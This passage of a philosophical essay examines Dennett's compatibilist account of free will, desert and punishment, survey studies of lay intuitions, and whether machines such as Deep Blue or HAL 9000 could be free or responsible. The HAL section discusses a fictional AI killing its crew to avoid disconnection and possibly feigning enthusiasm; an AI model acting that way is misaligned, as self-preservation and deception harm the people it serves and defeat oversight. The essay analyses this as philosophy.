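In practice, Dennett and Caruso want many of the same reforms. Dennett asks for drastically shorter sentences, penalties other than prison in most cases, better protection of prisoners' rights and more help with returning to society. He suggests that the prisons that hold white-collar criminals would be a good model for all prisons. Caruso holds that prisoners should lose their liberty but keep their other rights, including the vote. Pereboom says it is unclear whether their remaining differences about the treatment of criminals come from their dispute about desert.

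Tom Clark, who runs the website that published the exchange with Waller, argued there that Dennett should stop talking about "just deserts", because people take the phrase to mean that an offender's suffering is good in itself. Dennett replied that punishment is like food and water, which are necessary for something good in itself. He thus accepts Clark's point that suffering has no value of its own, and their remaining disagreement is about whether to use the phrase.

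However, Dennett's desert is as real as a home run, not just a name for useful policy. On his account, the state may punish only competent people who knowingly broke the rules, and the reason it gives them for the punishment is what they did. A footballer who kicks an opponent deserves his red card, and it would be odd to tell him that he is merely receiving an incentive.

Desert, on Dennett's account, also depends on the rules, as a home run does. The murderer on the island has no society left, so it is hard to see how he could still deserve anything. If Caruso's system kept people just as safe with less suffering, Dennett's own reasoning would favour adopting it, and then nobody would deserve prison. A retributivist will say that a change of policy could not make real desert disappear. Dennett can answer that money would also disappear if everyone stopped accepting it, yet the wealth people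 have today is real.

Caruso calls this position "quasi-retributive" and complains that it directs attention to the individual and away from the causes of crime. Whether it does is a question for social scientists. Dennett thinks people can hold someone responsible and still work to reform the conditions that person grew up in.

Caruso says that punishing people for what is beyond their control is unjust. Morris (2023), in *The Non-Moral Basis for Eliminating Retributivism*, charges him and Pereboom with inconsistency in rejecting retributivism on moral grounds. It is natural to ask how punishment can wrong anyone if nobody deserves anything. Caruso answers, following the philosopher Benjamin Vilhauer, that people deserve some things just because they are persons, whatever they have done, including to be treated only in ways they would rationally consent to. This is close to Dennett's idea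 of rules that competent people would accept, although Caruso thinks they would not accept punishment.

### A competent offender with a terrible upbringing

Tufts Now introduces the debate with an accountant who steals hundreds of thousands of dollars from his employer and offers his childhood poverty as an excuse. He turns out to have done it before. He is an easy case for Dennett, because he planned the theft and already knew the possible consequences.

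Ben is a harder case. His father beat him, nobody stepped in, and at thirteen he joined a gang because it was the safest place he knew. At 25 he robs a shop and wounds the owner with a knife. He is not mentally ill, and he would have walked past the shop if he had seen a police car. He has also kept promises to his friends when doing so took considerable sacrifice.

Dennett would first ask whether Ben is competent. The police car shows only that threats can influence him, but his promises show that moral reasons can too. So he belongs to the club and deserves a penalty. It does not matter if he barely qualifies, just as it does not matter if a home run barely clears the fence. Dennett says the question for someone in a terrible situation is "Did you rise to the occasion or not?"

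He also wants the system to make more allowance for luck, and he speaks warmly of mercy. He thinks South Africa after apartheid held people responsible and then pardoned them. But mercy is a favour, so Ben could not complain if he did not get it.

Dennett's theory seems to support a stronger claim on Ben's behalf. It justifies penalties as part of a bargain that competent people would accept, and Ben got a much worse bargain than most. People who did not know whether they would have a childhood like his would be unlikely to accept full penalties for those the system had failed to protect. They would want such people to get shorter sentences and more help. If so, Ben is entitled to both, although he is still to blame for the wound.

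Caruso would object to starting with Ben's state of mind on the day of the robbery. He calls this a "time-slice" approach and wants courts to consider the person's whole history. On his model, the state could detain Ben for as long as he was dangerous, and it would owe other children in Ben's position the protection he never had. The state could also protect the shopkeeper after Ben's release. McCormick imagines a student whose attacker returns to her small college after a year in custody, and Caruso replies that the state could forbid the attacker to go back.

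If Ben were plainly no longer a danger to anyone after a year, Caruso's state would have to release him, perhaps with some restrictions. Dennett's would normally keep him until the end of a short fixed sentence, because Dennett thinks a law without punishment is "just a suggestion". If Ben were still dangerous when that sentence ended, Dennett's state would release him, while Caruso's could hold him longer if it proved that he was dangerous.

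The shopkeeper may feel that a year is too little for what Ben did to him. Dennett and Caruso would both tell him that Ben's suffering has no value in itself. Dennett could add that the remaining months help make the law credible to others who might rob a shop. If that claim about deterrence is false, Dennett has no good reason to keep Ben in prison.

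## Whether Dennett changed the question

Dennett kept the terms "free will" and "just deserts" while giving up much of what many people mean by them. Critics say he therefore answered a different question from the one people ask. This charge differs from the complaint that he set the standard for free will too low. A doctor who says a patient has no fever because his temperature is below 40 degrees is using the wrong threshold, but she is still talking about fever. She would be talking about something else if she reported his pulse as his temperature.

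### Kant's turnspit

Compatibilists faced this charge long before Dennett. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant attacked thinkers who call an action free if its causes lie inside the agent. By that definition, a projectile in flight moves freely, and so does a clock, because it moves its own hands. He called this view a "wretched subterfuge" and "word-jugglery". If our actions were free only in the sense that our own ideas caused them, he argued, our freedom would be that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up.

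Kant also argued that every event in time follows necessarily from earlier events, and that because the past is no longer in my power, I am never free at the moment when I act. He thought it made no difference whether the causes are inside or outside me, or whether they are instincts or reasons, because they all have causes in the past too. This is close to van Inwagen's consequence argument.

Dennett has a good answer to the comparison with a turnspit, which is that a turnspit goes on turning after the meat has burnt, whereas a cook notices the smoke. This answer does not work against the argument itself, which applies to the cook as well. But even if the argument shows that compatibilists are wrong about what freedom requires, it does not show that they have changed the subject. Astronomers who thought the planets moved in circles were wrong, but they were still talking about the planets.

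Kant's charge of word-jugglery also requires him to show that people who ask whether a thief acted freely are asking about independence from the past. He thought they must be, since he believed that nobody could hold the thief responsible without it. But few people who say that a thief could have helped it have in mind the kind of independence Kant described. He held that the thief is free as a "thing in itself", outside time, and that someone who knew the thief's character and circumstances completely could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse.

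### James and the word "freedom"

The American philosopher William James revived the complaint in 1884 in *The Dilemma of Determinism*, where he named compatibilism "soft determinism" and called it "a quagmire of evasion". Soft determinists used "freedom" to mean acting without external constraint, acting rightly, or accepting the law of the whole universe. James said that freedom in these senses is no problem, since everyone agrees that we sometimes have it and sometimes lack it. The real problem, he said, was whether determinism is true, which is "an issue of fact and not of words". Because both sides claimed the word "freedom" for its pleasant associations, he proposed to drop it and speak of chance.

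He illustrated the issue with his walk home after the lecture. Suppose he takes Divinity Avenue. The powers that govern the universe then wipe out those ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall, with everything as it was, and this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist must say that one of these two histories was impossible all along. Yet nobody who watched both could tell which one, because each would seem to follow naturally from what came before.

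James wanted to show that chance is neither irrational nor frightening. Dennett made a similar observation about Kane's undetermined choices, but concluded that a difference nobody can detect is not worth worrying about. James thought the difference mattered because we regret something almost every hour, and regret seems to imply that things might have gone otherwise.

The charge of evasion is weak here, because Dennett says plainly that under determinism only one future is possible. He argues that responsibility does not depend on whether determinism is true, and though he may be wrong about that, he has not hidden James's question. The charge is stronger against his claim that determinism does not make everything inevitable. Steward showed that this claim is true in one sense of "inevitable" and false in another, and Dennett wrote as if the word had only the sense that suited him.

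### Harris and the conscious witness

In his 2012 book, Harris accused compatibilists of "a bait and switch". He holds that people feel identical to a channel of information in their conscious minds, and that the problem of free will is whether this conscious self is in charge. In his view, Dennett replaces the conscious self with the whole person, including everything that happens inside the body. Harris compares this to saying that we are made of stardust, which is true but does not match how we feel and has no influence on our moral intuitions or our courts.

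Dennett replied that Harris was being inconsistent. Both believe that the idea of an inner witness who makes all the decisions is a mistake, so a philosopher may correct it before asking whether people are free. Harris writes that, as the conscious witness of his experience, he no more initiates events in his prefrontal cortex than he causes his heart to beat. Dennett pointed out that this becomes plainly false if you replace the conscious witness with "my brain". The argument therefore depends on counting the prefrontal cortex as something outside the person, a move Dennett had described in *Elbow Room* as making yourself "really small".

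Everyday blame seems to support Dennett. Suppose Jane forgets her friend's birthday and her friend is hurt. Jane apologises, and she doesn't excuse herself by saying that she was never conscious of forgetting. People likewise take credit for a quick joke even though they don't know how they thought of it. But Harris would be right to object if Dennett counted everything inside the body as part of the self that acts. Most people would excuse a man whose tumour made him violent, even though the tumour is inside him.

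Dennett's account of control lets him draw a narrower boundary. Jane's memory is part of the system she uses to run her life, and it responds to her reasons, since she could have put the date in her diary. The man's tumour doesn't respond to his reasons. So the self to blame or praise is the whole control system, which includes more than the conscious witness but less than the whole body.

### Harris's reply

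In "The Marionette's Lament", Harris said that Dennett had misunderstood him. He was describing what people experience, not defending the theory that a little witness sits in the brain. In his view, people feel free from moment to moment without needing a theory of how minds work. They feel that they are the conscious source of their thoughts, and that feeling is challenged when they learn that their thoughts come from causes they could not see, feel or choose. Harris says that telling them those causes are also part of them does not help, because it answers a first-person feeling with a third-person theory.

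The reply is that Jane's failure to notice any causes of her decision does not show that there were none. Elizabeth Anscombe recalled saying to Wittgenstein that people once thought the sun went round the earth because it looked as if it did. He asked her what it would have looked like if it had looked as if the earth turned. It would have looked the same. Similarly, if unconscious causes produce Jane's decision, it will feel to her exactly as it does now, because she does not feel them.

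Harris also says that if people pay close attention to their experience, the illusion of free will disappears, and that "the illusion of free will is itself an illusion". If so, free will was never really part of the experience. It was a belief about the experience, a theory of sorts, which Dennett is entitled to correct. Harris could answer that a mistaken belief can still shape how people treat one another, which is what worries him most.

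### The sun, sunsets and Atlantis

Dennett compared free will to several things people have been badly wrong about. They once thought the sun went round the earth, but when they learned otherwise, nobody concluded that there was no sun. Sunsets are real, though they can mislead the naive. Colours are real, although atoms have no colour and most people's ideas about colour are confused. Psychologists talk about belief, attention and memory after removing much superstition from the everyday versions.

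Dennett also borrowed a story from Lee Siegel, who wrote a book about magic in India. When Siegel told people about the book, they asked whether it was about real magic, and he said no, it was about conjuring tricks. They used "real magic" to mean the kind that does not exist. Dennett thinks sceptics treat responsibility the same way. They agree that societies wisely hold some people responsible and excuse others, but they refuse to call this real responsibility.

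Harris accepts that the sun exists, and he counts thoughts, efforts and reasoning among the "suns" of the mind that any theory must keep. But he compares free will to geocentrism, the belief that the sun goes round us, which turned out to be false. He also imagines that nearly everyone believes in the lost city of Atlantis, and that philosophers comfort them by saying Atlantis is real because it is the island of Sicily. Sicily matches some of what people have said about Atlantis, but it never sank beneath the sea, and the sinking was a large part of why people found Atlantis fascinating.

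These comparisons cannot settle the argument, because each assumes an answer to it. Comparing free will to the sun assumes that Dennett has corrected a false belief about something real, while comparing it to Atlantis assumes that he has given an old name to something else.

### When correction becomes replacement

The philosopher Manuel Vargas distinguishes what people think about free will and responsibility from what they ought to think. His *revisionism* combines a diagnosis, that commonsense thinking is "incompatibilist in some deep way", with a prescription, that we should give up the mistaken part and keep most of our practices of praise and blame. In *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility*, Vargas (2005) argues that a moderate version of this view is better than standard compatibilism and standard incompatibilism. According to a review of his later book *Building Better Beings*,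 other compatibilists try to show that their principles explain our existing intuitions, but Vargas thinks this must fail because some of those intuitions really are incompatibilist.

A revisionist has to show that the revised concept is still a concept of the same thing. *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility* discusses two problems here, the *reference-anchoring* problem and the *normativity-anchoring* problem. Turned into questions, they make a good test for Dennett:

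- *Reference:* What connects the new account to the thing people were already talking about?
- *Normativity:* Why should that thing, correctly described, justify the practices that people thought it justified?

The sun passes both parts of the test. People pointed at the same object before and after Copernicus, and it warmed them just as well. Sicily fails on reference as a candidate for Atlantis, because people who told stories about Atlantis were not describing Sicily, even inaccurately. In witch trials, courts did point at real women, some of whom gathered herbs and quarrelled with their neighbours. But once people understood that these women could not do harm by magic, nothing was left to justify the trials. Someone who said that witches exist after all, because some women still gather herbs, would be replacing the concept.

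Dennett's account does well at picking out what people refer to as free will. In ordinary life, people use the phrase "of her own free will" to separate a woman who signs a contract willingly from one who signs at gunpoint, and they doubt the freedom of infants, sleepwalkers and people with severe dementia. The abilities Dennett describes distinguish these cases. Harris accepts that the differences are real and matter morally.

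Dennett's kind of self-control justifies only some of the practices that free will has been used to justify. It justifies keeping people to their promises, letting them run their own lives, and blaming or penalising them when they knowingly break fair rules. It does not justify eternal punishment, or suffering imposed for its own sake, as Dennett himself says. People who wanted free will mainly to justify such things would be right to feel that he had changed the question.

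Vargas asked in "Compatibilism Evolves?" (2005), a paper about *Freedom Evolves*, whether Dennett is a revisionist or a more traditional compatibilist. Dennett's replies to Harris partly support each answer. He says that Harris is probably wrong about what ordinary people believe, as a traditional compatibilist would argue. He also says that the popular notion "is a mess" and that he is trying to improve it, which makes him a revisionist. It is consistent to hold the second view as a fallback in case the first fails. But a revisionist should list clearly what people must give up. Dennett rejected basic desert, ultimate responsibility and the power to be absolutely unpredictable, but he did so in different places, and he rarely said outright that he was asking most people to change their minds.

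### What philosophers mean by free will

Even if ordinary people have something else in mind, Dennett may be discussing what philosophers call free will. Caruso and Morris report that the prevailing definition in the literature is the control that moral responsibility requires. They quote a 2007 book by Fischer, Kane, Pereboom and Vargas, whose theories differ greatly, as saying that much of the tradition has understood free will this way. By that definition, Dennett has always been writing about free will.

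This defence has a limit, because "moral responsibility" is ambiguous too. If it means deserving to suffer in the basic sense, Dennett agrees with Pereboom and Caruso that nobody has the control it requires. Pereboom observed that Dennett's version of compatibilism would make virtually everyone a compatibilist. Dennett took this as a compliment, since it would mean he had described a kind of free will that nobody wants to discard. It can also be read as a warning, because if a thesis is so modest that its best-known opponents accept it, they must have been denying a different one.

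So it is fair to say that Dennett answers whether anyone has the control needed for a defensible kind of responsibility. He thinks we should not be troubled that basic desert doesn't exist, because it could not exist in any universe, deterministic or not.

### Early experiments

Harris and Dennett both make claims about what ordinary people believe, and philosophers have tried to find out by asking them. In an early study published in 2005, Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner gave undergraduates who had not studied free will a story about a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a bank at a certain time in 2195, and he does.

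Of the students who read this story, 76 per cent said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In other versions he saves a child or goes jogging, and 68 and 79 per cent said that he did so of his own free will. Two thirds said that he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 38 per cent said that he could have chosen not to save the child. Some students must therefore have thought that he saved the child freely although he could not have done otherwise, which is how Dennett thought of Luther. In two further stories that conveyed determinism differently, about two thirds and three quarters of the students judged that the person acted freely.

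Dennett cited this study against Harris, who thought the students had not understood what determinism means. Harris suggested that people find libertarian free will so compelling that it is hard to get them to think clearly about its absence. The samples were also small, and all the students came from one university.

In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described determinism to participants in terms that were hard to overlook. In Universe A, everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before it. In Universe B, everything is caused in that way except human decisions. More than 90 per cent of participants thought our universe is more like B. Nichols and Knobe then asked half of them, in the abstract, whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. The other half read about Bill, who lives in Universe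 A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that strong emotion was distorting people's judgement, so in another experiment they compared a rapist with a man who cheats on his taxes. The table gives the percentage of participants who said it was possible for him to be fully morally responsible:

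| | Rape | Tax cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Universe A (decisions determined) | 64 | 23 |
| Universe B (decisions not determined) | 95 | 89 |

If emotion leads people into error, their answers about tax cheating are more trustworthy, and those answers favour Harris. But according to *Forget the Folk*, a meta-analysis of thirty studies concluded that emotion may have little effect on whether people give compatibilist answers. That weakens the explanation based on emotion and leaves the conflict between the abstract and concrete answers unresolved.

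The finding that almost everyone thinks human decisions are not determined gives Harris some support. But people may believe their choices are undetermined without meaning "undetermined" by "free". Almost everyone once believed that the sun moves, and they kept the word "sun" when they learned that the earth does. The important question is what people would say about free will if they became convinced that determinism is true.

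### Do people misunderstand determinism?

Some philosophers think that people who give incompatibilist answers have usually misunderstood the question. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a survey of this research, explains the *bypassing hypothesis*, according to which people wrongly suppose that if determinism is true, what we want, believe and decide makes no difference to what we do. They rightly think that nobody could be free if that were so, but determinism does not imply it.

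Harris unintentionally provides an example. He says the objection he hears most often is that, without free will, it is pointless to write books or try to convince anyone of anything. He takes this as a sign that people believe in libertarian freedom. But people who raise this objection seem to assume that without free will, arguments would have no effect on anyone. Their idea of free will then includes being open to persuasion, which is close to what Dennett means by it.

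A post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog interprets the same evidence differently. When researchers ask whether actions in a deterministic universe depend on the agents' beliefs and values, people say no. The post argues that researchers should not correct this answer, because it accurately reveals what people believe. That is a good reason to report the answer, but it doesn't show that Dennett has changed the subject. Someone who thinks determinism rules out free will because it would cut actions off from beliefs and values is wrong about determinism, and her idea of free will may still be compatible with it.

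But bypassing cannot explain all the incompatibilist answers. *Freedom From What?* (2022) found that participants who took determinism to rule out freedom generally did not deny that desires and decisions cause actions. *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* found that most participants understood that, given the past, the people in the stories had to act as they did. Unreliable participants recruited online may explain earlier reports of massive misunderstanding. Even so, many people in one of the same studies interpreted determinism as fatalism or thought it made mental states ineffective.

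Other work suggests that many lay people are incompatibilists. In a doctoral thesis at Munich, Carstensen found that lay people regard free will as incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. He also compared *dualists*, who think the mind is non-physical, with *physicalists*, who think everything is physical. Physicalists at first seemed more strongly incompatibilist, but only because they more often took determinism to mean that mental states do nothing. Once he corrected for this misunderstanding, the two groups did not really differ. Incompatibilist thinking is therefore not just a by-product of believing in souls, as Harris's and Dennett's attacks on the inner witness might suggest.

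### Culture, souls and responsibility

Ivar Hannikainen and a large international group published the broadest study in 2019, surveying 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages about wrongdoers who were not the ultimate source of their actions or could not have done otherwise. Participants tended to hold the wrongdoer morally responsible in both cases. American, European and Middle Eastern participants attributed more free will and control to wrongdoers who were the ultimate source of their actions, and were more willing to blame and punish them. Being the ultimate source mattered much less to Asian participants. So Kane's demand for ultimate sources has some popular support, which seems to be stronger in some cultures than in others.

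The same study found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone resists tempting wrong answers, were more likely to think free will is incompatible with determinism. This counts against the idea that incompatibilism is a careless mistake. But it is weak evidence that incompatibilism is true, since most professional philosophers, who have thought about the question much longer, are compatibilists.

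Researchers also disagree about the place of the soul in people's idea of free will. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* reports that, among 1,800 people surveyed in the United States and Singapore, belief in a non-physical mind predicted belief in free will better than views about determinism did. However, Andrew Vonasch, Roy Baumeister and Alfred Mele concluded from four experiments in 2018 that most people think of free will as the ability to choose without constraints. A minority thought a person without a soul would have less free will, but only because they thought she would be less able to make conscious decisions. These findings fit together if people who believe in souls think the soul is what does the choosing. They could then be right that people choose, even if they are wrong about the soul.

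*Forget the Folk* suggests that people's opinions about free will also depend on what they want to protect. In one of its studies, participants became less inclined to think that free will is compatible with determinism after reading that moral responsibility could survive without free will. Apparently some people had called the two compatible because they wanted to keep moral responsibility. Dennett similarly starts from the varieties of free will worth wanting. His method therefore has a precedent in everyday thinking, but the similarity may also make us suspicious of it, since wanting something to exist is no evidence that it does.

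### How far the studies can decide the charge

In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung (2025) systematically reviewed the psychological research and found the evidence on determinism, dualism and consciousness inconclusive. In a comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Sam Murray writes that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis found that people tend to give inconsistent answers to questions about determinism.

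Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, thinks traditional philosophical questions lead the same person toward conflicting answers. He rejects the more obvious explanation, that some people have compatibilist intuitions and others have incompatibilist ones. If he is right, there is no single popular concept of free will for Dennett to have abandoned, and any consistent theory, Harris's as much as Dennett's, has to contradict some of what people are inclined to say.

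The results limit what both men can claim. Dennett cannot say that his account describes what ordinary people already think, because too many of them give incompatibilist answers even when they seem to understand the question. Nor can Harris say that ordinary people obviously understand free will as the uncaused kind. But even a unanimous survey could not show that a revised concept is illegitimate, since surveys before Copernicus would have found nearly everyone agreeing that the sun goes round the earth. It would also leave Vargas's questions about reference and normativity unanswered.

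On the evidence, Dennett revised the concept of free will without changing the subject. The phrase "bait and switch" also implies deception, but he told his readers what he was leaving out. Still, someone who hears only that free will is real may well think that her choices have no sufficient causes. Dennett came to see this. Why Evolution Is True's *Is Dennett rethinking free will?* (2014) quotes at length a discussion in which he said that the everyday concept has two nearly inconsistent criteria: free will must be morally important, and a determined choice cannot be free. He had always given priority to the first.

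At a workshop organised by the physicist Sean Carroll, scientists advised Dennett to leave the phrase "free will" to the incompatibilists and ask instead whether science threatens what he called moral competence. He said he was beginning to see the benefits, although it would take a lot of work to avoid misunderstanding. James had made much the same proposal about the word "freedom" 130 years earlier.

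Apart from the phrase "free will", Harris and Dennett agree about a great deal. Harris accepts that people can plan, respond to reasons and improve themselves, and that a normal adult differs in these ways from a psychopath. But he thinks that if we fully understood why a murderer became what he is, it would be irrational to hate him, and he fears that talk of free will encourages such hatred. Dennett's theory doesn't require the shopkeeper whom Ben wounded to hate him, since it gives Ben's suffering no value of its own. If the danger is in how people understand the phrase, researchers could look for it by telling one group that Dennett's kind of free will exists, describing the same abilities to another group without using the phrase, and comparing how harshly the two groups want to punish.

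## Which machines would be free on this account

Even if Dennett was still talking about free will, he may have set the standard for it too low. If free will is only a set of abilities, an engineer might build them into a machine, and many people feel that a freedom engineers can install is not real freedom. Dennett accepted that a machine could in principle be free. Whether this is a problem for his account depends on which machines would qualify and what abilities they would need.

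### Mindless parts

Dennett thought that people are machines of a kind. In a passage from *Freedom Evolves* that List quotes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, he describes a person as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, and says that we are "made of mindless robots and nothing else". If a person made of such parts can be free, mindless parts do not by themselves stop a machine from being free. This does not show that any machine is free. A heap of sand also consists of mindless grains, and nobody thinks it is free, so whether a machine is free depends on what its parts do together.

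In a letter to the newspaper that had published Laurie Taylor's interview with Dennett, a reader named Richard Wilson agreed that freedom had evolved but denied that a robot could be free. He argued that a computer's next state follows automatically from its current state and inputs, so the computer on which he was typing "has no choice". He thought brains were different because neurons are analogue and can oscillate, and "oscillation defeats determinism".

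A deterministic system can change. In the Game of Life, a row of three cells turns into a column of three and back again forever, and each step follows strictly from the one before. Wilson is right that his word processor isn't free, since it never compares one course of action with another. But his own reason rests on determinism, so it would apply to every deterministic system, including a person in a deterministic world. It is a version of the consequence argument rather than an objection specific to machines.

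### McCarthy's simple free will

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to give robots free will because he thought they would be more useful with it. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, proposed that an agent has free will of a basic kind if it works out the consequences of several possible actions and does the one whose consequences it prefers. For two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, in a situation *s*, the rule is:

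Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*); otherwise *a*₂

Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if the agent did *a* in situation *s*. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers more money. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million, so he does the first. Result gives an outcome for each action without settling which one John will do, and in that sense it describes a future with two branches. His preference for more money then determines which branch he takes. So a deterministic agent considers more than one possible future in choosing the only action it will in fact take. McCarthy thought our sensation of free will arises because we can observe ourselves considering these outcomes before we choose.

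In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) explained what it means to say that a deterministic machine *can* do something it won't do. Suppose an engineer connects three small machines. The first and third send numbers to the second, which adds them to a running total that starts at 0. The first machine's program makes it send a 2 first, so the total goes past 1 and never returns to it. To find out what the first machine can do, McCarthy disconnects its output and asks what would happen if the second machine received other numbers instead. If the first of these were a 1, the total would reach 1, so the first machine can bring the total to 1, but it won't. The third machine cannot, because nothing it sends could undo the 2.

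This is close to Taylor and Dennett's broad method, since it varies what the machine does and keeps its surroundings fixed. McCarthy thought a robot should use this notion when deciding what to do, because a robot that is still reasoning has not yet computed what it will do. But anything with an output has abilities of this kind, even a thermostat, and an agent has free will in McCarthy's sense because it compares the results of the different things it could do.

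Dennett thought that free will depends on how a system works inside as well as on how it behaves. A program that plays noughts and crosses by considering its options has free will in his sense. The game has so few positions that a programmer could write another program that makes the same moves by looking them up in a table, but that program would not have free will. No table could cover the whole of chess, so a chess program that plays well must be looking ahead.

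McCarthy suggested a similar test for apes. An ape pulls a lever to the left or right, and a prize bounces off six baffles, each set one of two ways, before reaching either the ape or a rival. There are 64 possible settings. An ape that learned on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further practice would probably be predicting where the prize would go, since it could not have memorised the answers.

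McCarthy's standard is far too low for responsibility, but he did not offer it for that purpose. He set praise and blame aside as needing more structure, and he ascribed only a minimal free will to chess programs. He also distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them. A chess program may have thirty legal moves and score each one, whereas a human player also notices that her position is cramped and tries to give herself more options. Greedy John compares two sums of money but has no such knowledge of himself, and he could never notice that he is greedy.

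### List's three conditions

List asks for more. In his view, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency:* it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities:* it has different courses of action to choose from.
- *Causal control:* its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in somewhat different circumstances. If I raise my hand because I intend to vote yes, my intention passes both tests. A sleepwalker's intentions do not make the difference to her movements in this way.

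To decide whether a system meets the conditions, List recommends asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour well. Dennett defined an intentional system by the usefulness of such assumptions, whereas List treats their usefulness as evidence that a system meets the conditions, not as what makes it meet them.

A thermostat would not be free on this account, because we can explain its behavior just as well by treating it as a mechanical switch. A simple chess computer would not be free either, for the reason List gave when he denied that it has real options. He says that calling it free would credit it with richer abilities than it plausibly has.

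List's treatment of chess is less secure than his treatment of the thermostat. To predict the next position, we usually have to say that the program makes the move with the highest score, and List concedes in a footnote that this may bring choice back in. Nobody could have followed a really strong program position by position, either. If a system counts as free when people can't in practice explain it without talk of choice, Deep Blue seems to qualify. List says that a system too complex for any other practical explanation could count as free. Whether a machine is free then depends partly on how much calculation the people explaining it can do, which is odd.

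Intentional agency is the condition that language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it, might not meet. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots", which put together likely words without believing anything. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that a system trained only to predict words might still form beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps it predict. Gurnee and Tegmark found units inside such models that reliably encode where places are and when things happened. Researchers can therefore investigate whether a given model has stable beliefs.

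List also thinks it doesn't matter that many AI systems act only when prompted, since a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes.

List separates free will from consciousness. On his view, an outside observer can in principle establish that a system has free will, while consciousness is what it is like to be the system. So a being with no experiences could choose and control its actions, and a being that only watched a stream of experiences might control nothing. He expects people and other complex animals to have both, but he does not think this is true by definition.

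List also separates free will from responsibility. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but they cannot bear moral responsibility because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. This greatly weakens the objection that his standard is too low, since meeting it would not be enough to make a machine deserve blame. Dennett cannot give the same answer because he defined free will as moral competence. He needs a higher standard than List's, and he had described one in the 1990s.

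### Deep Blue and HAL

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) considered whether a court should convict such a machine. Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which in law depends on a person's purposes and beliefs or on her negligence. It does not require feelings, so Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who is famous for his lack of emotion, could be guilty of murder.

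Many computer programs already have purposes and beliefs in the sense of the intentional stance. In 1996 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took an undefended pawn away from the attack. Its designers did not find that move and would not have dared to play it. Dennett concluded that Deep Blue deserved the credit. We may congratulate the IBM team too, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents when he wins.

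This is already a reply to the idea that a programmed machine's achievements all belong to its programmers, but it does not make Deep Blue a moral agent. Deep Blue could not cheat, and it had no other way to do wrong in chess. A human grandmaster might lose on purpose to keep a promise or save a life, and we might blame her if she insisted on winning, but Deep Blue had no information about promises or lives.

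That information would not be enough either. The machine would also need senses, and time to deal with what it sensed while doing other things. Above all, it would have to monitor its own thinking for bad habits, oversights and dead ends. In Dennett's terms, it would have to become a higher-order intentional system, which he called "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility".

Deep Blue did monitor itself a little, since it avoided searching the same line of moves twice, but this was a fixed policy built in by its designers. It could not discuss the themes of its own play, or notice, criticise and alter the settings that determined how it searched and valued positions. If it always overvalued its bishops, it would go on doing so until an engineer stepped in, whereas a human player who lost three games that way might work out why and change her judgement. Dennett thought the software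 for such self-criticism would dwarf the whole Deep Blue project and produce "a radically different sort of agent".

HAL is meant to be an agent of that sort. When something unusual happens, it says it has never seen anything quite like this before, so it notices the novelty as well as reacting to it. It also complains of suspicions it cannot put out of its mind. An agent that can report its own states can also misreport them, and HAL's claim to be enthusiastic about the mission may be sincere or a desperate ploy. Dennett thought that an agent able to mean anything must also be able to be insincere.

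Dennett thought the most practical way to build such a machine was to let it learn in a body among people for years, because writing out all its knowledge by hand would take far too long. But he did not think this history was necessary. Once one machine had learned, engineers could copy it by the thousand, and each copy would have the same moral standing as the original. This fits the view that Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed, is as responsible as his double.

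### Training and brainwashing

HAL might still have an excuse. It might have gone mad under the stress of the mission, or acted under duress because the astronauts were planning to disconnect it. Dennett imagined himself as HAL's lawyer, arguing that disconnecting HAL would have been assault and not murder, since it would only put HAL into a coma from which someone could wake it. If HAL didn't know that, its trainers may be partly to blame.

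Brainwashing is the excuse that matters most for machines in general, because people deliberately shape whatever dispositions a machine has. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, people trained HAL for its mission, but people also train students, and good training makes students more responsible. Dennett distinguishes training from brainwashing by asking whether the agent can still think for itself afterwards. It can if it remains open to rational persuasion, new evidence and further considerations. If it has become "more or less impervious to experiences that ought to influence us", it is less responsible.

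The word "ought" matters because how often an agent changes its mind does not settle whether it is free. An agent that never changes its mind is not always brainwashed, since Luther would not have changed his and we admire him for it. A weak-willed person, meanwhile, changes her mind whenever someone frowns at her. We have to know which considerations are good ones before we can tell whether an agent is open to them, and people will sometimes disagree about that. For the same reason, a machine is not excused because somebody else gave it its values, since what matters is what it can do with them now.

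### Agents built on language models

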